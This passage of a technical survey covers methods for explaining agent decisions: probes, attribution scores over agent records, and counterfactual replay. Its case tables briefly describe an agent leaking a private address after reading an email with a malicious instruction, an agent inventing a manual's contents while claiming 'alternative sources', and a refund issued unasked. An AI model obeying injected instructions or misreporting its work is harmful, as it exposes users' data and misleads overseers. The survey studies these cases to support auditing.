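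With the constructions, researchers start from a known algorithm and look for it in the weights. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) instead trained a three-layer transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments, then tried to work out what it was doing.

The context records another agent's exploration as a sequence of transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A query state follows, and the network must give the best action there. One task uses a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in an unknown cell. The other uses a tree-shaped maze with 127 states in seven levels, where the agent can stay, go back toward the root or take either branch. Every state appears as a list of ten random numbers, and each test environment uses new ones, so the network cannot recognise a place from training.

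In the grid, one reward in the context was enough for the network to play almost perfectly. When the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, often through cells not visited in the record. A policy that chose actions at random took a shortcut in 2% of tests.

Textbooks divide reinforcement learning into model-free methods, which learn how valuable each state or action is, and model-based methods, which use a model of the environment to plan. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of both. To test for model-free learning, they trained linear probes to read the value of the current state from the network. In the tree, the probes worked only within two or three steps of the reward, so the value signal they found could not guide an agent through the rest of the maze. In the grid, the probes worked well everywhere, but they worked even better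 when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance instead of the number of moves. The network seems to have stored geometry, which a probe can use to approximate value.

A planner would have to consult the states between the query and the goal. Integrated gradients, the attribution method from the Atari diagrams, gave high scores to transitions near the query and near the goal and almost none to those in between. Fang and Rajan then blocked the query's attention to the intermediate states, and the network still chose correctly.

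They propose that the network in the grid task joins neighbouring transitions into a map, computes the direction from the query to the goal, and picks the action that points that way. By the second layer, probes could recover both the query's position and the direction to the goal. Blocking attention to transitions near the query or the goal hurt performance in that layer but had little effect in the others. With this explanation, a reader can also predict a failure that a list of the agent's past choices would not suggest. All the training grids were open, so a wall between the agent and the goal would probably defeat the strategy.

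The tree calls for something else. Only six of the 127 states, those on the path from the root to the reward, require a turn into a branch. Everywhere else the right move is back toward the root. Fang and Rajan propose this procedure:

1. While processing the context, the network links transitions backwards from the reward to the root, and marks the tokens that lie on this path.
2. When the query arrives, it looks for marked tokens that contain the query state.
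3. If there are none, it goes back toward the root. If there are some, it reads the correct branch from them.

Probes could recover the mark from the memory tokens. The researchers also restricted which tokens the query could attend to in the last layer. The output did not change when they kept only the tokens that contained the query state, or only those on the path. Performance fell when they kept only those off the path.

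Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither model-free nor model-based. For the tree, whether it counts as model-based depends partly on the definition, because tracing a path backwards from a goal is a kind of planning, and the network does this before it receives the question. Their tests rule out only planning at the moment of decision.

The more important finding for explanation is that a memory token can contain more than the event it records. When the network turns left in the tree, it may read a single token. That token is useful because of its mark, which depends on other transitions, including the one that reached the reward, but a list of influential items would include only the transition the token records.

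### Prediction errors in a Llama model

All of these networks were trained on reinforcement learning tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Llama 3 70B, which was trained to predict text, does anything similar. In the main task, the model chooses left or right, arrives in a state called Apple or Orange, then chooses again and receives a reward. Each run had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven. The model did much better than chance and often found the best policy, unlike the version with 8 billion parameters.

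The researchers compared the agent's choices with three simple rules. Q-learning fit best, with a misfit score of 2,729. It is a TD method that computes its error using the highest-valued next action, whether or not the agent takes it. A version that counted only immediate reward scored 2,864, and a rule that repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers examined the network's activations with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features. A penalty keeps most features close to zero at any one time, in the hope that each will have a single meaning. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. It jumped when a reward was unexpected or a choice led to an unexpected state.

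When they then set this feature to zero before each choice, the model earned less and behaved less like Q-learning. Switching off another feature in the same layer, the one least correlated with the TD error, did not have this effect. Forcing the TD feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of values and TD errors in later layers.

Two further tasks gave similar results. In a 5 × 5 grid, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent more accurately when the context showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Switching off four TD features made its predictions much worse, while switching off four control features made little difference. The last task had no rewards, and Llama predicted the next item in a random walk through a network of 15 linked items. Switching off one feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible score is roughly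 25%, because each item has about four neighbours. The signal soon reappeared in later layers, which suggests that the model computes it in more than one place.

This is good evidence that the features matter, but weaker evidence that they are TD errors. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and it was the best match among the features of 80 layers. The control is also lenient, because a feature almost unrelated to the TD error may have little to do with the task. A feature that tracked reward or surprise, but not the TD error, would have been a stricter control. The interventions mostly made the model perform worse. It would be more convincing if raising the feature after a lower-than-expected reward made the model return to the choice that led to it. Demircan and colleagues note that they studied one model, trained new autoencoders for each task, and did not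 find the circuit that computes the errors.

### Telling one procedure from another

In Fang and Rajan's tasks, someone else gathered the experience. An agent at work gathers its own, so how it learns affects what it can learn from. Wu and colleagues study this case and prove that a transformer can approximate a wide range of interactive algorithms over a fixed number of steps. The range is so wide that the proof is almost no help in identifying which algorithm a given model uses.

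They therefore compare the model with a list of candidates, on histories where the candidates disagree. In the bandit example, a cruder rule would be to repeat a choice after a payout and switch after a failure. In the first run, this rule differs from the rule based on odds only at the fourth pull, where it switches to B. In the second run, the two rules make the same choices, so a researcher who had only that run could not tell which one the agent followed.

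The measure is the average difference between the model's action probabilities and a candidate's. If the model is within ε of one candidate, and every two candidates are at least Δ apart, that candidate is certain to be the closest whenever

Δ > 2ε

This follows from the triangle inequality, because any other candidate is at least Δ − ε away, which is then more than ε. Wu and colleagues choose the histories before looking at the model, so that they can't select ones that suit a favoured answer.

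In their test task, the agent must identify a hidden target and can consult tools of known cost and reliability before it answers. The researchers can compute the best policy exactly. Models trained on the final result came closest to this policy. Models trained on a score for each step's immediate progress came closest to a short-sighted rule that judges a query by how much it would improve the next answer. As the researchers gave each action more credit for later progress, the models moved from the short-sighted rule toward the best policy.

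Probes showed that the models tracked the probabilities of the possible targets about equally well under either kind of training. The two kinds of training led the models to act on those probabilities differently, so an explanation that described only the models' beliefs would have missed the difference. Wu and colleagues note that the method finds the closest candidate on the list, which may not be the algorithm the model runs.

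### From small tasks to working agents

The contrast between the two kinds of training also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that received the tools as written descriptions, and it persisted when those descriptions were reworded. This is probably the best sign that the approach can work for language agents, though the descriptions still gave each tool's reliability in numbers and the model chose from a fixed list of actions. A coding agent, by contrast, has to judge from an error message how serious the problem is.

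Language agents also respond to things that the formal algorithms leave out. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave the arms of a bandit meaningful names. Informative names made language models explore less, which helped when the names matched the rewards and hurt badly when they did not. In the two-armed example, k would no longer be enough to predict the next pull, because the pull would also depend on what the model already associates with the names. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) cites a study in which language agents explored too little, partly because they favoured actions that had come up often. If a Q-learning model were fitted to such an agent, these habits would affect its parameter estimates, and it might still fit fairly well.

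Another difference is the scaffold. Fang and Rajan's network stored its intermediate results in the tokens of its context. If a scaffold replaces that context with a summary, those results are lost and the model has to recompute them from the summary. For the bandit, a summary such as "A paid twice in three pulls" preserves k. If the summary is only "A seems good", k is lost, and the agent can't know whether to switch after one more failure.

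I would therefore expect the specific algorithms to carry over poorly, and the method of comparing candidates to carry over better.

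## Which parts of the past an action depended on

The attribution methods in this section aim to find out which earlier items led to a particular action. They alter one part of the past and measure how the agent's probability of taking the recorded action changes. The next section covers methods that instead let the agent continue from the altered point.

### Gradients that fade

The cheapest score is a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why this works badly for early inputs. In a recurrent network, the score of the input at step t for an output S at the final step T is

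|∂S/∂xₜ| = |∂S/∂h_T × (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ × … × ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) × ∂hₜ/∂xₜ|

The bracket contains one factor for every step between the input and the action. In an LSTM, they argue, each factor shrinks to roughly

oₜ × (1 − tanh² cₜ) × fₜ

where cₜ is the content of the memory cell, fₜ is the forget gate, which controls how much old content survives, and oₜ is the output gate. None of the three terms can exceed 1. If each factor is 0.9, a T-maze signal 50 steps back retains 0.5% of its score, while the junction retains all of it. The explanation would then credit the turn to the junction alone.

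This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the cell's content can pass from step to step through the forget gate alone. A gate at 0.999 would preserve 95% of the gradient over 50 steps. But stable memory can also make gradients small. Li, Wu and colleagues found that trained recurrent agents recover from tiny disturbances to their memory. If this agent does the same, a tiny change to the signal would fade in the corridor, and the gradient would be near zero even though swapping "left" for "right" would reverse the turn.

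Ismail and colleagues tested an LSTM on 100-step sequences that were noise except for one informative block. When the block was in steps 30 to 70, the network classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, so it must have used the block, but the overlap between its gradients and the informative inputs was 0.000. When the block came earlier, the network did little better than guessing, so that case can't show whether gradients identify the inputs a network used.

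They also trained networks to identify a person's task from brain scans covering the task and a rest period after it. Over 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's gradients ranked highest came from the rest period, although networks trained on that period alone did no better than chance. Removing the top tenth of inputs ranked by the LSTM's gradients lowered its accuracy by 2%. Removing the top tenth chosen by a modified network lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM relied heavily on inputs that its own gradients had ranked low.

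At every step, the modified network receives a weighted mix of all inputs so far, which gives early inputs a short path to the output. The method requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing agent.

### Replacing past events

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, replace whole events instead of changing them slightly:

1. Choose some past events to keep, and replace the others with an average event from the training data.
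2. Run the network through the altered sequence from the start, so that its hidden vector changes too, and record the output.
3. Repeat this for many choices of events.
4. Fit a linear model, g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if event i stays and 0 if it does not. With suitable weights on the different choices, wᵢ approximates the event's Shapley value.

Replacing the T-maze signal removes its information completely, so its effect can be detected even when the signal came long before the action. But this method can take a lot of computation, because there are 2ˡ ways to choose which of l events to replace. Bento and colleagues reduce the computation by grouping old events. They work backwards from the latest event, splitting the sequence at each step into an older and a newer block and calculating the Shapley value of each block. Each split takes only four runs. Once the older block's value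 falls below a threshold, they treat that block as a single event.

They tested this on a recurrent network that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. With a threshold of 0.025, the median sequence length fell from 138.5 events to 14. The scores also became more stable, though their spread across ten repeated calculations was still about as large as the scores themselves. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's output and earlier events for 59%. In one case, the latest transaction contributed almost nothing, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48 to the total score of 0.84.

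Grouping works here because old events rarely matter much, but in the T-maze the oldest event is the important one. Suppose the probabilities are the same as in the earlier Shapley example, with the signal in place of the memory feature. Wherever the split falls, the older block contains the signal, so its value is 0.275. That is never below the threshold, so the algorithm groups nothing. An exact calculation with 51 observations would need over two quadrillion runs, so sampling would be necessary. Someone who knows the maze could group the corridor cells and leave the signal separate, which reduces the calculation to eight runs.

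Replacing events with the average event also has the same weakness as an arbitrary edit to the hidden vector, because the average may never occur. In Bakker's three-digit code, the average observation over a ten-step run is (0.85, 0.2, 0.85), which no agent ever receives.

TimeSHAP explains one output at a time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, a 2024 paper on intensive care patients, adapts it to explain the output at every step using the events up to that point. Explaining an agent that acts at every step requires this version.

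### Revealing the record piece by piece

A language agent's record consists of messages, tool results, retrieved memories and the agent's own written thoughts. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) first look for the components that mattered to an action, then for the sentences within them that mattered.

They reveal the record C₁, C₂, … in its original order and, after each component, compute the log-probability that the model would produce the final action a. A component's score is the increase when it appears:

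ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ),  gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

They introduce the idea with a customer-service agent. A customer asks about a delayed parcel, and the agent immediately issues a refund. Nothing has failed and the customer may be delighted, but nobody asked for a refund. The agent's memory contains earlier refunds that received high ratings. The log-probabilities below are invented to show how the method would work here.

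| Revealed so far | Log-probability of the refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −12.0 | |
| Customer's question | −9.0 | 3.0 |
| Retrieved memory | −3.0 | 6.0 |
| Agent's thought | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The memory has the largest gain, so the next stage examines its sentences. For a sentence s, with C standing for the record up to and including the memory, the two scores are

Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

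Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

The drop is large if the action becomes much less likely without the sentence. The hold is high if the sentence alone makes the action nearly as likely as the whole record does. The final score is their sum. The numbers in this table are also invented, and log p(a | C) is again −3.0.

| Sentence in the memory | Log-probability without it | With it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
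|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The refund earned a top rating." | −8.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| "The last parcel was also late." | −3.4 | −10.0 | 0.4 | −7.0 | −6.6 |
| "The customer prefers email." | −3.0 | −13.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |

Both scores come from Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, who used them to improve the citations in a model's answers. They point out that log p(a | C) cancels in the sum, which leaves

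log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s)

Chuang and colleagues keep the user's question in the context throughout, but Qian and colleagues' formula for the hold leaves only the sentence. A model given only "The refund earned a top rating" is unlikely to call a refund tool.

### Eight constructed cases

Qian and colleagues tested eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also used this model to compute the probabilities. They designed seven of the tasks and took the other, the web-search question, from a public benchmark. The refund example is not among the eight, though the spending case is similar.

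| Task | What the agent did | Component with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Spending advice | Recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | User's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
| Parcel delivery | Moved the delivery to a garage during a storm | Memory update recording heavy rain and high risk |
| Fitness coaching | Suggested gentle exercise after a knee injury | Agent's own earlier reply about the injury |
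| Reading email | Leaked a private address | Email with a malicious instruction |
| Questions about a memo | Answered correctly | User's questions |
| Web search | Wrongly answered "Belarus" | First search results |
| Writing a manual | Invented the contents after its searches failed | User's request |
| Adding up costs | Calculated the total correctly | Contents of the file |

In the manual case, which is the most useful example, the agent claimed to have found "alternative sources", but the scores pointed to details in the user's own request. The memo case is less satisfying because the questions scored higher than the file, even though the answers came from the file. Within the file, the sentence scores did pick out the right lines. The questions and the file both mattered, but a single ranking can't show that the questions set the task and the file supplied the facts.

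Five people then marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five chose. The drop-and-hold score ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of the components tested. The figure was 81.25% for both leave-one-out, which uses only the drop, and ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of many random deletions. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, a difference of two components. The comparison covers only sentences within components that the first stage had already selected, so it doesn't test that selection.

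### Larger tests

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for selecting components on about 1,350 runs. A language model labelled the main cause of each action, and the labels were checked automatically and reviewed by people. The table shows how often each method ranked that cause first. The last two columns cover only runs with at least one other component between the cause and the action.

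| Action | Gain | Leave-one-out | Gain, distant causes | Leave-one-out, distant causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% | 31.7% | 30.1% |

Leave-one-out seems clearly better overall, but only because it does better on causes immediately before the action. On distant causes, which are harder for a person to spot, the two methods perform about the same and are usually wrong.

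In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) got even worse results for the gain. When they used three small models to score actions by GPT-4.1, the gain ranked the correct source first in 26%, 7% and 0.1% of cases, while leave-one-out did so in 32% to 45%. The gain still ranked the correct source in the top three in 42% to 57% of cases, which suggests that some other component regularly took first place. The test was also somewhat unfair to the gain, because each case involved a specific question, such as which policy justified the action, and the gain can't take a question into account.

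The labels in all these tests reflect what a reader thought was responsible. A model may have relied on something else, so a method that disagrees with the labels could still be right.

### The order of revelation

The gain for the T-maze signal can be zero even when the action depended on it. Suppose a language model turns left with probability 0.001 anywhere except the junction. At the junction, the probability is close to 1 if the model saw a left signal and 0.5 if it saw no signal. Revealing the signal and then the corridor leaves the probability at 0.001, and revealing the junction raises it to nearly 1. In natural logarithms, the gain is 6.9 for the junction and zero for the signal. If the junction were revealed before the signal, the gains would be 6.2 for the junction and 0.7 for the signal.

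The Shapley value avoids dependence on a single order by averaging over all of them. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead give each order π a weight w(π):

φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) × [v(i and the items before it) − v(the items before i)]

If v is the log-probability of the action and all the weight is on chronological order, this equals Qian and colleagues' gain. Frye and colleagues explain that putting causes before their effects favours root causes, while the reverse order favours immediate ones. An investigator can therefore choose the order to suit the question, or average over several orders, which takes more computation.

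A fixed order also has a drawback. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that assuming a causal link between two items can change their scores even if the link has no strength. For example, two notes from the same memory search appear in some order, though neither influenced the other. If they contain the same information, the first gets the credit.

### Items that repeat each other

Suppose the refund agent retrieves two memories about highly rated refunds, and whichever is added first produces nearly all the gain. Leave-one-out then scores both near zero, because removing one still leaves the other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents return the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent doesn't change the score, so leave-one-out gives none of them credit. Shapley values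 would give each agent a third of the points.

The hold score provides some protection against duplicates, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the record. In the invented example, if a duplicate of the rating sentence raised the log-probability without the original from −8.0 to −3.2, the original's drop would fall from 5.0 to 0.2. Its hold would still be −2.0, so its total would be −1.8, well above the totals for the sentences about the late parcel and email.

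For agents with many stored memories, *MeClear* (2026) measures what each memory adds to many different subsets of the others. If a harmful memory has a duplicate, its effect becomes visible in the subsets that exclude the duplicate. The method treats a leave-one-out score near zero as inconclusive, which seems right, since a remaining duplicate can hide the effect of removing one copy. Searching the record for repeated facts and removing all the copies together takes less computation.

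Deletion doesn't help if the model already learned the fact in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion could identify the source behind a model's claims. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, deleting one source at a time (leave-one-out) scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Even removing all the supplied text scored only 0.62 to 0.75, probably because models could often give the same answer without it.

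Test sets can make the problem look smaller than it is. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that uses deletion to choose its correct answers and discards ambiguous cases. The benchmark had kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose evidence appeared more than once.

### Contexts that never occurred

Deleting a component can leave a tool result without the request that produced it, or a reply without the question it answered. The model may then assign the action a lower probability because the text no longer makes sense. Frye and colleagues address such mismatches in ordinary data by drawing the missing values from cases that fit the visible ones, as Beechey and colleagues did for hidden state features. For an agent, this might mean replacing a memory with another that the same search could have returned. In the refund example,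 a memory about a customer who was happy with a tracking link would be a better comparison than a blank space.

Revealing the record in order avoids broken contexts, because the agent actually passed through each partial history. But it is unnatural to ask for the final action too early. Halfway through the T-maze, the probability of "turn left" is almost no evidence of what the agent remembers.

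### Thoughts that take the credit

Language agents often write down what they are about to do. Suppose the refund agent writes, "I'll issue a refund, since customers rate those highly". The log-probability of the refund might then rise from −7.0 before the thought to −0.5 after it. The thought's gain would be 6.5 and the memory's only 2.0, although the memory prompted the thought. Leave-one-out might give the memory a score near zero, because the thought still repeats the memory's content after the memory is removed.

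Qian and colleagues' fitness case shows this pattern. The user reported the knee injury, but the agent's reply to that report got the highest score. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they applied leave-one-out to unsafe runs. The three components it ranked highest included, on average, 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the harmful action, but only 21% to 29% of the steps through which the attack had spread.

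An investigator can then ask which earlier component made the thought more likely. Repeating this step produces a chain, which in this example runs from the refund back to the thought and then to the memory. Each link adds a chance of error, and the chain assumes that the written thought influenced the action. A later section examines that assumption.

### Asking a specific question

An action usually has several parts with different origins. When an agent cancels a flight, the decision may come from a company policy and the booking number from the customer's first message. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a question about one part, such as where the booking number came from. A small model compares the recorded action with an alternative that lacks that part. The method takes the gradient of their difference, then gives more weight to words that resemble those in the question.

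In the T-maze, comparing the log-probabilities of "left" and "right" shows the signal's effect more clearly than looking at "left" alone. Removing the signal lowers the log-probability of "left" by only 0.7, because the agent still turns left half the time, but it reduces the difference between the two log-probabilities from 6.9 to zero.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the ranking of sources changed with the question. They divided one by the correct source's rank and averaged the results, so a score of 1 would mean the correct source always came first. The correct source for the original question scored 0.67. When they asked a different question about the same action, that source's score fell to 0.36, while the correct source for the new question scored 0.70.

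A system that combined three small models found the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole record. But on questions about where a value came from, the system was right in only 36.5% of cases, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet. In 73% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the original source. For example, one agent found a postcode in an old order and used it in two updates. When asked where the postcode in the second update came from, the system chose the first update instead of the old order.

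### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Model runs per action |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The network's weights | One forward and one backward |
| TimeSHAP | Outputs for altered histories | Up to 32,000 in the fraud study |
| Gain | Probability of a given action | One per component |
| Drop and hold | Probability of a given action | Two per sentence |
| Liu and colleagues' ranking | Weights of a small substitute model | Two forward and one backward |

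Computing gradients takes few runs but a lot of computer memory, and Qian and colleagues ran out of memory on their longer cases. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial model services typically don't reveal how likely the model was to produce a given text. An investigator can instead estimate this probability by sampling the model's action many times, but this is expensive and can't measure the probability of a rare action.

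The alternative is to score the record with an open model instead of the agent's own. Liu and colleagues found that the substitute that best reproduced the agent's actions was not always the best at ranking sources, and that some substitutes ranked them better than the agent's own model did. This is convenient for tracing information through a record, but it also suggests that the scores reflect how the texts relate to one another more than how a particular agent used them. Liu and colleagues distinguish their traces from a causal account of the model's internal computation.

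## Replaying a run with one step changed

In a counterfactual replay, an investigator restores the run at a recorded step, changes that step or a memory, and runs the agent forward from there. The agent can then act differently after the change. The scores in the previous section show how a changed past affects the probability of one recorded action, without letting the agent act differently in between.

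Suppose a T-maze agent saw a left signal, turned left and earned a reward of 4. The investigator restarts the run and shows the agent a right signal instead, but leaves the reward on the left. The agent walks down the corridor, turns right and gets −0.1. If the investigator changes the signal but makes the agent repeat its recorded actions, it turns left and still earns 4. So changing the signal lowers the agent's reward by 4.1, entirely because it changes the agent's later turn.

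*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this idea to language model agents. The method changes one step, reruns the rest with the same model, and measures how the outcomes shift. Shah argues that the step where an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided on it. Reading the log is a poor substitute for a replay, since the best methods identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

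Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adopts Shah's five ways of changing a run. An investigator can redraw the step's action from the same policy, force a particular action, force an observation, alter the context or alter the policy. Mahale mostly redraws the action, because the agent could have taken the new one. Removing a step may put the agent in a situation that never occurs.

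### Total, direct and mediated effects

Let y be the outcome of the original run and Y the outcome of a replay. The investigator replaces the action aₖ at step k with a new draw a′ₖ, and u stands for the random numbers that the later steps use. Mahale distinguishes these effects:

total effect, fresh randomness = 𝔼[Y | aₖ := a′ₖ, new u after step k] − y

total effect, original randomness = 𝔼[Y | aₖ := a′ₖ, original u after step k] − y

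direct effect = 𝔼[Y | aₖ := a′ₖ, original actions after step k] − y

For both total effects, the agent makes its later decisions again. With fresh randomness, chance events can also turn out differently, while with original randomness only the changed step can make the agent decide differently. The direct effect holds the later actions fixed, so it excludes whatever the step did by influencing them. The mediated effect is this excluded part, calculated as the total effect with original randomness minus the direct effect. In the T-maze example, the total effect is −4.1 and the direct effect is zero, so the mediated effect is −4.1.

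### A four-step chain

Mahale tests the definitions on an artificial run in which each step produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1 if a random number u₃ between 0 and 1 is below 0.9. Otherwise it does the opposite.

The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call:

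y = 0.5 a₁ + 0.5 a₃

In the original run the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, with u₃ = 0.77, so y = 1.

| Step | Direct | Mediated | Total, original randomness | Total, fresh randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1, decisive retrieval | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2, no influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redrawing step 1 gives 0 or 1 equally often, so with fresh randomness the outcome averages 0.5, which is 0.50 less than the original. Redrawing step 0 has no influence on anything, but the replay also flips the coin for step 1 again, so the outcome still averages 0.5. Steps 2 and 3 get equal scores for the same reason, since both replays redraw the tool call. It has a 10% chance of coming out as 0, so the outcome averages 0.95.

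Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 have exactly the same total effect on every run of this chain when replays use fresh randomness, so running more replays would not distinguish the useless step from the decisive one.

When the replay keeps the original randomness, redrawing step 0 has no effect, because step 1 gets the same coin flip as before. Redrawing step 1 still has an effect of −0.50. Half the time step 1 comes out as 0, the tool call copies it because u₃ is still 0.77, and the outcome falls to 0. If the investigator holds the tool call at 1, the outcome in those cases falls only to 0.5. The average outcome is then 0.75, so the direct effect of step 1 is −0.25. The other −0.25 comes through the tool call.

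Shah instead proposes choosing the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. Mahale tried this rule on 60 runs of the chain, and it chose the tool call every time, although the retrieval had the largest total effect with original randomness in 52 of them. Mahale doesn't count this against Shah, because the rule finds where the outcome became settled, while the largest total effect finds the step whose own action made the difference. An investigator therefore has to say which of the two a report describes.

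Changing steps one at a time can miss the joint effects of several steps, so Shah estimates Shapley values over the steps. In a test with a known answer, two interacting steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received roughly zero. The total was 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91.

### Zeros that mislead

In about one run in ten, u₃ is 0.9 or more and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, so one is 1, the other is 0, and the outcome is 0.5. If the investigator redraws the retrieval and keeps u₃, the tool call changes whenever the retrieval does, so the outcome stays at 0.5. On these runs the retrieval, which is the decisive step, therefore has a total effect of exactly zero, just like the useless steps, although its direct effect is still 0.25 in size. Using fresh randomness instead of keeping u₃ doesn't help, because the total effect is still zero on these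 runs.

The total effect is exactly zero only when the two paths have equal weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total effect on such a run would be 0.1 in size and the direct effect 0.3. Partial cancellation like this is probably more likely than exact cancellation, so a small total effect from a single run is weak evidence that a step did nothing.

A redraw can also give an effect of zero because the agent always takes the same action. A well-trained T-maze agent turns left every time after a left signal, so redrawing its turn never changes anything, although forcing it to turn right would lower its reward by 4.1. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original, since a replay in which it never differed can't measure the action's effect.

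Splitting an effect into shares also causes problems when its two parts have opposite signs. Mahale gives the example of a retrieval that directly supports approving an application but also makes a later check raise a flag. In a version of the chain with y = 0.2 a₁ − 0.8 a₃, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through the tool call, for a total of +0.30. The mediated share would be 133%, so it makes more sense to report the two effects with their signs.

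The direct effect also has a weakness, because it can depend on events that rarely happen. Changing the retrieval to 0 while pinning the tool call at 1 creates a combination that the agent would have produced only one time in ten. For a language agent, this may mean deleting a memory but keeping a later thought that quotes it.

Mahale has checked all this only on small constructed chains. Mahale also proposes a test of whether the steps that matter in a working system can be identified from its ordinary logs, but has not run it because no such system was available.

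### Reusing a language model's randomness

To replay a language model with its original randomness, the investigator needs to know how chance entered each choice of token. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe an approach introduced by Chatzi and others and by Ravfogel and others. It uses Gumbel-max sampling:

next token = the v with the highest λᵥ + Uᵥ

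Here λᵥ is the model's score for token v, and Uᵥ is random noise drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the model chooses each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. The investigator can keep the same noise, change the context and see which token the model chooses.

Suppose the refund agent chooses a refund with probability 0.7 and a tracking link with probability 0.3. Without its memory of highly rated refunds, the probabilities would be 0.4 and 0.6. These numbers are invented. Each score below is the logarithm of the option's probability, with the noise then added.

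| | Noise (refund, link) | Scores with the memory | Scores without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.16, −0.70: refund | −0.72, −0.01: link |
| Second run | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.14, −0.70: refund | 0.58, −0.01: refund |

The memory changed the outcome in the first run but not in the second, although the probabilities were the same in both. Of all the runs that end in a refund, 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 57%, would have ended in a refund even without the memory. Replaying a run with fresh randomness can't show whether it is one of them.

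If nobody saved the noise, the investigator has to infer it. The recorded token was chosen, so its noise was probably high, and the investigator can sample many sets of noise that would have led to the same choice. Replaying the changed run with each set gives a probability for each outcome.

The environment has randomness too. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study an agent that configures a mobile phone network from an operator's written request. After seeing the result, the operator may want to know what a different request would have led to. The method reuses the model's Gumbel noise, and a neural network infers the phone network's random conditions from the observed results. The method then runs the new request in a simplified simulator under those conditions.

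The researchers used a detailed network emulator in place of the real system so they could rerun it with the same seed to get the true answer. Over 100 test cases, the simplified simulator predicted data rates with an average error of 0.15 when given the right random conditions. Running the new request with new randomness gave an error of 0.33 in the simulator and 0.28 in the emulator.

### When the contexts diverge

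Reusing the noise works best while the two runs are still similar. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the original run and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the change. The change moves 0.1 of the probability from the first token to the third, so no method can make the two runs choose the same token more than 90% of the time. Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise makes them match about 87% of the time.

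A common alternative lays the tokens end to end between 0 and 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number falls. In this example the two runs agree only 80% of the time, because shrinking the first token's stretch also shifts the second token's, even though the second token's probability hasn't changed. When 18% of the probability had moved, Mahale found that agreement fell from 63% with 32 tokens to 0.4% with 100,000. Maximal coupling keeps agreement at 82%, the best possible value, for any number of tokens, but it needs the probabilities from both runs at every draw. These results come from artificial distributions, and Mahale has not tested them on a language model.

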